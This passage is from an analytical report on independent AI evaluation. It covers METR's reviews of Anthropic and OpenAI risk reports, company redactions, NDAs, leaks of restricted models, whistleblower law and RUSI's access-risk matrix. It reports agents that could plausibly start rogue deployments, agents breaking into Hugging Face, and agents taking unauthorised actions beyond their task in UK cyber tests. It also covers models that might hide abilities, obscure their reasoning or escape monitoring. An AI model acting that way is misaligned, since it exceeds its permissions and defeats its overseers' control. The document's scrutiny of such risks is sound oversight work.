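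A week before planned publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but they had no right to stop publication. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

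Control over facts still gives a company some influence over conclusions. If METR wanted to call a company's security weak because it had missed three of ten simulated attacks, the company could delete the figures but not the word "weak". METR would then have to make the criticism without its main evidence or leave it out. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and a claim is harder to defend in public when the evidence for it is confidential.

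METR also let each company withdraw for any reason, without public disclosure, at any point before the company had approved the use of any of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any companies besides the four named ones started the process. If a fifth had withdrawn after reading an alarming private report about itself, the published report could have been accurate about the other four and still made the industry look better than it was. There is no evidence that this happened.

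The option to leave silently also strengthens a company's position while it stays, because METR could lose all of the company's non-public material by pressing for one awkward fact. But the option may have helped persuade four competitors to join a process that was new to all of them. That argument will weaken if METR repeats the exercise, as it tentatively planned to do in late 2026, since companies will know what to expect. METR could at least publish the number of companies that began, though there are so few large developers that people might guess which had left.

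The report opens with a redaction statement, according to which no company had redacted information important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR says the companies did remove several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It describes this as a subjective judgement.

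METR says it accepted these terms because its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit, set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. It stands by its conclusions and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

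The lack of comparisons between companies may be the greatest loss to readers. A regulator deciding which company to examine first would want to know which had the weakest safeguards. But a company that expected to come last would have had a strong reason to withdraw silently, so METR may have had to choose between ranking the companies and keeping them all involved.

### What companies withheld from 2025 to October 2026

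METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the reports that needed the developer's approval. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions that METR cannot easily test itself. These include that the developer did not train the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance. METR's tests could be misleading if an answer were false, so its conclusion about GPT-5 depended partly on the accuracy of OpenAI's answers. METR later used a similar checklist with Anthropic.

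METR began reviewing Anthropic's own reports that August. The first covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR the report with and without its redactions and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they were fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research.

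METR checked the scope of the redactions, the reasons given for them, whether they fairly balanced Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they were material to its disagreements with the report. It found them justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to its assessment covered how much computation had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material, and the public version then described the kind of evidence METR had seen. METR could not directly verify the computation estimates.

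Anthropic's answers to the assurance checklist also stayed confidential, though METR disclosed how one of them had changed. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to make its reasoning look harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had also hoped to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

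Anthropic's revisions improved its report, but they also meant that readers didn't see some of METR's criticism. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it addressed this problem by publishing its reviews of both the report it first received and the revised report. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review. Between the two reviews, Anthropic's changes led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

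The public version of the Opus 4.6 report omitted five passages. Anthropic attributed four of the redactions to "intellectual property protection" and one to public safety. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) broadly accepts these reasons, but points out that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It judged that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

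METR also reworded one minor criticism at Anthropic's request, because the original wording would have revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor in size and training. METR told readers about the change and said that none of its major conclusions depended on what it had removed.

Anthropic's private answers seem to have affected the review more than the five redactions did. METR asked more than two dozen questions and marked the places where the answers led it to soften or drop a criticism. Sometimes it could explain why. For example, it disclosed that an automated check for harmful incentives had failed on 4% of Anthropic's training environments, and that a basic human review of those environments had largely reassured it. In another case, it said that Anthropic had explained why Opus 4.6 refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research, but did not repeat the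 explanation. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave such information out of its report.

Anthropic's next risk report contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. METR's review, published in May, covered the section on AI doing AI research. METR notes that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work. It did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more, but concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). A company can therefore withhold a good deal of evidence without redacting anything, and a count of redactions would not reflect this.

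In October, METR published its next review, which covers the part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers state that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review and that no conclusion changed during Anthropic's checks. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

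### The November 2026 assessment

METR published two documents on 5 November. The shorter, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared another part of the August report with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

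The two versions of the August report differed on this point. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. It is hard to see how knowing this would have helped a competitor.

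The longer document was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

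METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

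This fell short of what Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, when it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, but in November the public received the conclusions with much less of the evidence.

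Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Evidence about how AI speeds up research partly shows how to do research faster, so publishing it could help competitors and hasten the acceleration that worries METR. But Anthropic would also want to keep such methods secret if it cared only about profit.

The table compares the company's rights in six of METR's publications with the importance of what was withheld.

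| METR publication | What the company could do to METR's text | Did withheld material matter to METR's conclusions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review it before publication under an NDA | Yes, on computation and how the models differed; Anthropic then published a summary |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact it or veto it | Not greatly |
| Frontier Risk Report | Remove non-public facts, but not veto the report | No, except where METR noted it |
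| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact it or veto it | Yes, on the strength of monitoring |
| Research review, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Yes, on whether the threshold had been crossed |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Yes, for most of the best evidence |

In March METR had said that it wanted companies to give up the general veto and keep only the right to redact. The November terms were much closer to that. They also came with the most extensive redactions, probably because METR had spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and had seen more secrets than a written report would have contained.

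### Relying on hidden evidence

Readers can check the size of the acceleration better than some other parts of the November assessment, because METR published an analysis of it based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate is close to its main benchmark result, so the hidden evidence does not seem to have changed the estimate much, though it may have made METR more confident.

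Readers will find it much harder to judge whether the acceleration will continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, and regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration also relies partly on evidence readers cannot see, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the estimate of recent speed than METR's account of its causes or future.

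This problem remains even if readers trust METR to be honest. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had warned about such cases in September. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. She accepts that outside scientists generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, outsiders can also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

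Anthropic's risk report stated that none of the 16 employees surveyed for the Opus 4.6 review thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic disclosed in the model's published safety document that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after the company followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them. If Anthropic had kept these details confidential, readers would have seen only a unanimous result.

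Cotra also argues that publishing evidence helps companies copy each other's safety methods. This argument applies well to methods of catching misbehaving agents, which everyone benefits from sharing, but less well to evidence about faster research, because other companies would copy the acceleration. Full publication may therefore be the wrong standard for the November assessment, although that does not justify every redaction in it.

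A redaction statement tells readers less than the evidence would, but it is still useful. Without one, they might assume that METR had only the visible evidence and judge the conclusion by that alone. The statement also comes from someone who has read the missing passages, whereas California's law lets a developer justify its own redactions. A company that knows METR will announce a large redaction also has some reason to redact less.

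Readers cannot learn from the statement whether the hidden evidence would make them more worried or less. The statement also covers only what METR saw. If a company declined a request or never mentioned an important document, METR could still truthfully report that no redaction had affected its conclusions. METR also decides what counts as important, so a reader who doubts its judgement about the evidence has similar reason to doubt its judgement about the redactions.

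Some critics doubt METR's judgement, or at least its independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

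METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. METR also uses access and tokens from several developers in its general research and engineering. Company staff who speak to METR can get into trouble with their employers. Contact with METR was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

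Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, but the charge that it cannot be critical is weaker. In 2026, METR found one Anthropic conclusion inadequately supported, called another part of a risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and suggested that the company might have crossed a threshold earlier than it had said. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests a subtler effect. METR appears to keep its main conclusions but not press for every awkward detail, so readers have more reason to worry about omissions than about the published claims.

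Letting someone else examine the same evidence would reduce reliance on METR. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A British parliamentary committee asked for it on 27 November. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

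The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. His argument is stronger than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what competitors might learn. Anthropic could still object that a committee of MPs has less practice than METR at keeping such secrets. The MPs would also need expert help to interpret evidence that had divided specialists. Byrne asked for the report by 11 December.

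## Leaks and alleged breaches of confidence

Developers have some reason to worry about who can use their unreleased models. In 2024, artists testing OpenAI's Sora video generator opened it to the public without permission. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a contractor. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. The dismissals are the hardest of these cases to judge, because one of the three was the company's technical contact for METR and OpenAI has not disclosed what it believes he did wrong.

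### Artists open Sora to the public

In February 2024, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that makes short videos from written descriptions. It did not release the model, but let some artists, designers and filmmakers use it early in return for feedback. On 26 November, a group put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where anyone could make videos with Sora. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, the page seems to have used the testers' authentication tokens, which identify a user to an API. Visitors could make clips of up to ten seconds, but they did not get the model's weights.

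The group of artists that reportedly leaked OpenAI's Sora included at least two members of its early-access programme, according to Data Phoenix, an AI newsletter. More than 600 artists signed the letter that accompanied the leak, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists*, though many of them may never have had access to Sora.

The artists addressed their letter to "corporate AI overlords". Fortune (2024) reported that they said OpenAI had invited them as testers and creative partners but was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They also objected to doing unpaid research and development. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*, they disliked OpenAI's tight control over the programme and over what people said about it, but were not against AI.

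OpenAI rejected the accusations, saying that hundreds of artists had helped it choose new features and safeguards, and that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), the company said it asked artists only to use Sora responsibly and not to share confidential details.

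The artists described a stricter rule, which required OpenAI's approval before they shared any video widely. Both descriptions could be accurate. If a tester's outputs count as confidential, as they do in the contract excerpts OpenAI published a year later, a short promise of confidentiality also lets the company control what testers show other people.

The artists announced the leak themselves, so OpenAI did not need to investigate to discover it. The company cut off access after about three hours, apparently for every early user, including those uninvolved in the protest. It released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December, so the leak does not seem to have delayed the launch much, if at all.

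The damage was small because the page stopped working as soon as OpenAI blocked it. Three hours of access to a language model with reduced safeguards would be far more serious, because someone could get working instructions for an attack in a few minutes and would still have them after the account was closed.

### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a small group of companies, including Apple and Goldman Sachs, access to Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it regularly since.

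The group reportedly got in through a contractor's systems. Tom's Hardware attributes the breach to a worker at the contractor who already had some access to Anthropic's services and let others in. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group guessed where to find the model. The group does not seem to have needed a sophisticated attack on Anthropic itself.

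Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account. A live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but there is much less evidence about what the group did with it. The same unnamed person claimed that the group's members avoided cybersecurity work, and outsiders could not check this without Anthropic's logs.

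An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). The statement did not confirm that the access had occurred. The reference to a report suggests that Anthropic learned of the problem from someone else rather than from its own monitoring.

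The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic also said it had found no evidence of an effect on its core systems. This is reassuring about the weights, which none of these reports describes anyone copying. But Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of what people could do with its answers, and an intruder can get those without touching the company's core systems, so the finding is less reassuring about misuse.

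The forum users were not testers and had presumably signed nothing. Anthropic could sue the contractor if their contract required it to control access, and could ask prosecutors to consider charging the users under the federal hacking law. But similar leaks could happen in any scheme that gives many organisations access to a restricted model, including the government's trusted-partner programme. If each of the roughly 100 organisations that De Mooy counted in that programme had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 1% is invented, and some organisations are much more careful than others, but a developer's risk grows quickly with the number of partners, and each partner may have contractors of its own.

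### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. As employees, they had much broader access than outside testers do.

Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. METR published its report in late August. Balesni also worked with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow what a model is doing and why. Wang was a programme manager on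 the safety team.

OpenAI first said the three dismissed researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". After they published a letter on 8 October, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, which it called a significant breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told TechCrunch about a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken.

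This last description suggests that sharing information with an evaluator was at least part of the complaint. Yet OpenAI's reply to Forlini did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders cannot tell how much METR had to do with them. The company may have been protecting the privacy of its former staff or preparing for a lawsuit.

The three researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not removed it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the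 executive within minutes.

Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and Bot Mutiny report that the researchers wrote in the letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them and had kept managers informed. The researchers also denied giving The Information the material for a September article about a technique that could make OpenAI's newest models harder to monitor. Only in Korbak's account is communication with METR the stated reason for dismissal, although many summaries apply that reason to all three.

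Most of the evidence needed to settle the dispute is still secret. OpenAI has not identified the information or said who received it. It is unclear whether Korbak told METR something he was not allowed to disclose, or used a channel that OpenAI had not approved. The company's rules at the time may not have specified what he could disclose or through which channels. The researchers described the investigation as unprecedented and said that policies "were being developed in real time". In October, Bot Mutiny found no report that anyone outside the company had reviewed either side's account.

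The timing somewhat supports the researchers' suspicion of retaliation. All three had posted in September about safety concerns or the pace of AI development, and METR's report on an embarrassing incident had just come out. But OpenAI might also have discovered real breaches while looking for the source of the leak to The Information. Three different complaints surfaced in the same week, which could mean that they were a pretext or simply that the company had searched its employees' records. The public evidence does not establish that the researchers broke a clear rule, or that OpenAI punished them for their views.

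Even if Korbak told METR too much, the commercial harm was probably limited. METR works under confidentiality terms and has internal precautions, so information it receives would not normally reach a competitor or lose its status as a trade secret. A developer can still reasonably insist on knowing what its staff have shared. But if the developer decides everything an investigator hears, the investigator is less likely to learn what the developer would prefer to hide.

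The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending or narrowing outside audits. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two AI research organisations, Goodfire and Transluce, so the company's work with METR continued.

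The fear of narrower access has more support. Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused the shortfall.

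OpenAI had made similar dismissals before. In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo reported that the company had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shown a safety document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. Balesni made much the same defence in 2026. In both disputes, the employee decided which details were sensitive, and the company apparently thought that employees should not make that decision.

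### Legal protection for speaking out

Two months after the 2024 dismissals, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, they wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. US law already protected some disclosures regardless of such agreements, and California has since protected others, but whether a disclosure is protected depends heavily on who receives it.

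Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal trade secret claims. It applies when someone discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that fails to do so cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee or contractor under the federal trade secret statute.

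The immunity covers only claims under trade secret law, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing someone or excuse breaking into a computer to get the information. The official must also be American, so an engineer who confided in the UK AI Security Institute would not qualify.

California's SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a concern, and from enforcing a contract that stops them from reporting one. The employee must reasonably believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

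SB 53 also makes the federal immunity more useful because it forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer claims in a published summary that its model gives attackers little help, but an employee has seen internal tests that show the opposite. Before 2026, the employee might have struggled to name a law the developer had broken. Now the employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53 to California's attorney general, and the federal immunity should cover any trade secrets in the report.

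The table compares the two laws by recipient.

| Who hears the concern | Federal trade secret immunity | SB 53 protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, for a confidential report of a suspected violation of law | Yes |
| A manager, or a colleague in a safety role with authority to investigate | Seldom needed, since the secret stays inside the company | Yes |
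| The employee's own lawyer | Yes, for the same purpose | Not listed |
| The UK AI Security Institute | No | No |
| A private evaluator such as METR | Probably not | No |
| A journalist | No | No |

SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on an unrelated product would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 does not protect METR's staff either, because they are not the developer's employees. If METR learned under an NDA that a developer had lied to the public, the federal immunity would cover its researchers if they told an official, but not if they published the evidence.

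SB 53 gives an employee who sues over a dismissal an advantage. Once the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If one of the OpenAI researchers had made such a report to a manager, the company might have to give an explanation in court that it has not given publicly. But general worries about monitorability might not be specific enough to qualify as a protected report, and talking to METR would not qualify.

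A lawyer might argue that the federal immunity covers disclosures to METR, because the statute protects disclosures made to an official "either directly or indirectly". That could cover an employee who asks METR to pass evidence of lawbreaking to an agency. Applying it to Korbak's situation would be a stretch, since he described ordinary contact with an investigator, not a report to the government. His best argument is that he had permission, because trade secret law does not penalise disclosures made with the owner's consent, and consent can be implied from a person's duties. Even a complete defence to a trade secret claim would not necessarily get him his job back.

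There is a reasonable case for closing this gap, because a private evaluator may understand a technical warning better than an attorney general's office would, and has usually already signed an NDA that protects the developer's secrets. Opponents could reply that evaluators are not accountable to the public and that anyone could call themselves an evaluator. Legislators could meet this objection by protecting disclosures only when they go to an evaluator the developer has engaged and concern the subject it was engaged to examine.

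### Which leaks an NDA can deter

The cases differ in how much a confidentiality agreement could have helped.

| Risk | Example | What an NDA can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate disclosure | The Sora protest | Deter people who expect to be identified and have something to lose | Stop a determined protester, or an anonymous source who expects to escape |
| Stolen or shared credentials | The Sora tokens, shared without OpenAI's permission | Forbid a tester to share a login, and make testers more careful with it | Bind a thief, or anyone else who has signed nothing |
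| Weak contractors | The reported Mythos access | Require security measures, and settle who pays after a failure | Secure the contractor's systems |
| Disputed permission | The OpenAI dismissals | Define in advance what people may share, and with whom | Deter someone who believes the disclosure is allowed |

NDAs probably deter professional evaluators more than other testers. METR would lose access to several developers' models if its staff leaked one company's secrets, and the researcher responsible might not work in the field again. The Sora artists had much less to lose, since OpenAI was not paying most of them and they no longer wanted to take part. OpenAI could have threatened to sue, but suing artists who had already accused it of exploitation would have drawn more attention to their complaint.

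Technical controls work better than contracts against misused credentials and contractors with weak security. If each tester has a separate login that works only on approved devices, the developer can shut off one account without suspending everyone. A request limit would also have reduced how much the public could do with the Sora page. These controls would not stop a tester from describing a model to a journalist, so developers need contracts too.

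These cases involved companies' own staff, testers and contractors, so they are weak evidence of how well governments keep developers' secrets. Government testing has had other kinds of security failure, such as the agents' unauthorised actions during the UK institute's cyber tests. In an oversight letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar's office (2026) notes that those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and that their task did not require the actions. There is no indication that confidential information got out, but an agent that can reach outside services could in principle send them a developer's secrets or the institute's own test questions. An NDA would not restrain an agent, and the officials running the test may not know what it has sent until they read the logs.

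A strict NDA can make disputes over permission worse. If it treats everything an employee knows as confidential and leaves exceptions to a manager's judgement, a cautious employee will tell an outside investigator as little as possible. That may suit the developer, but it makes the investigation less useful. According to Wang, the message to OpenAI's remaining staff was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI disputes this, but it has not said publicly which disclosures broke its rules, so its employees cannot learn from the dismissals what they may disclose.

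## Proposals for more secure access

Developers and evaluators can reduce some of these risks without waiting for new laws. A study by Hurel and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) is the broadest attempt to match precautions to risks. Engineers have also tested hardware that hides a developer's model from the tester and the tester's questions from the developer. Both efforts deal mainly with preventing leaks and much less with who may publish test results.

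### RUSI's map of the risks

RUSI's taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025 on the risks of outside testing in general, the risks of each type of access, and ways to reduce them. Through these workshops and individual consultations, the project drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, security research, government and civil society. The taskforce considered only closed models and left out testing by regulators and law enforcement, so its advice does not directly cover the European Commission's new powers.

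Hurel and colleagues arrange the threats by how much access and skill an attacker needs. Operational failures, such as leaving a file in an open folder, need no attacker. Adversarial probing, such as jailbreaking a model through its ordinary interface, takes some skill. The most demanding threats are stealing the model, learning enough about its training to rebuild it, and altering it.

An attacker can also use one level of access to gain a higher one. Someone who steals a tester's password for a limited API, for example, might use it to reach systems that hold more sensitive material. Hurel and colleagues therefore warn against treating any kind of access as harmless. They single out stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after a test, because both make the other threats worse.

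### The matrix applied to two tests

The study's main tool is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps a good deal but is not the main route, and "low" means it helps only indirectly.

Suppose one tester sends 200 questions about biological weapons to an unreleased model through a private API. Another tester changes the model's internal parameters to find out whether it is hiding an ability. The matrix gives these ratings:

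| Risk | Sending questions | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | Medium |
| Rebuilding it from knowledge of its training | Low | Not applicable |
| Altering the model | Not applicable | High |
| Getting past its safeguards | High | High |
| Using it to cause harm | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium |
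| Access that continues after the test | Medium | High |

The first tester has no access to the weights, but the risk of theft is still medium because someone can train a copy on a model's outputs. That normally takes very many outputs, so 200 answers would be of little use, and a limit on requests would keep the risk low. The risk to safeguards is rated high and is harder to reduce, because finding ways past them is often the purpose of the test. The developer can require the tester to report any bypass privately and can close the account automatically when the test ends.

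For the second test, the developer could supply a separate copy of the model, keep it on its own servers and delete it afterwards, so the tester's changes would never reach customers. However, until the developer deletes the copy, a thief could use it to cause harm. Hurel and colleagues suggest isolated environments for fine-tuning and systems that block anyone from exporting the weights. Their table of precautions has no entry for altering the model, although they rate that risk high for this type of access.

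The matrix also has no row for model versions with reduced safeguards. A stolen login to such a version would be much more dangerous than one to an ordinary version, so a developer that relied only on the ratings for sending questions would take too few precautions.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they don't give the probability of a leak. They are useful as a checklist but weak grounds for refusing a test. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of the study is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

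### What the taskforce recommends

Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and policymakers to agree on terms for levels of access, perhaps those of Charnock and colleagues. They also want shared security practices. Evaluators would request only the access they need, AI and cybersecurity specialists would work together more closely, and developers and evaluators would agree in advance how to respond to a breach. They also propose collecting evidence from real tests to revise the matrix.

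The last proposal may be the most valuable, because there is little public evidence about how often outside testing causes leaks. Companies have a reason to hide embarrassing incidents, so Hurel and colleagues suggest sharing some information selectively or privately. They cite the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content, as a possible model. Private sharing would help developers improve their controls, but outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a developer's fear of leaks was reasonable.

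Some of the taskforce's precautions conflict with the testers' need for secrecy. The taskforce recommends that developers review patterns in testers' queries and that both sides log and review sessions, but these practices could reveal the test questions to the developer. Secure enclaves are meant to protect both sides' confidential information.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and a tester can use one together. Their method relies on PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, and works roughly as follows:

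1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which uses them to create a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate that lets anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
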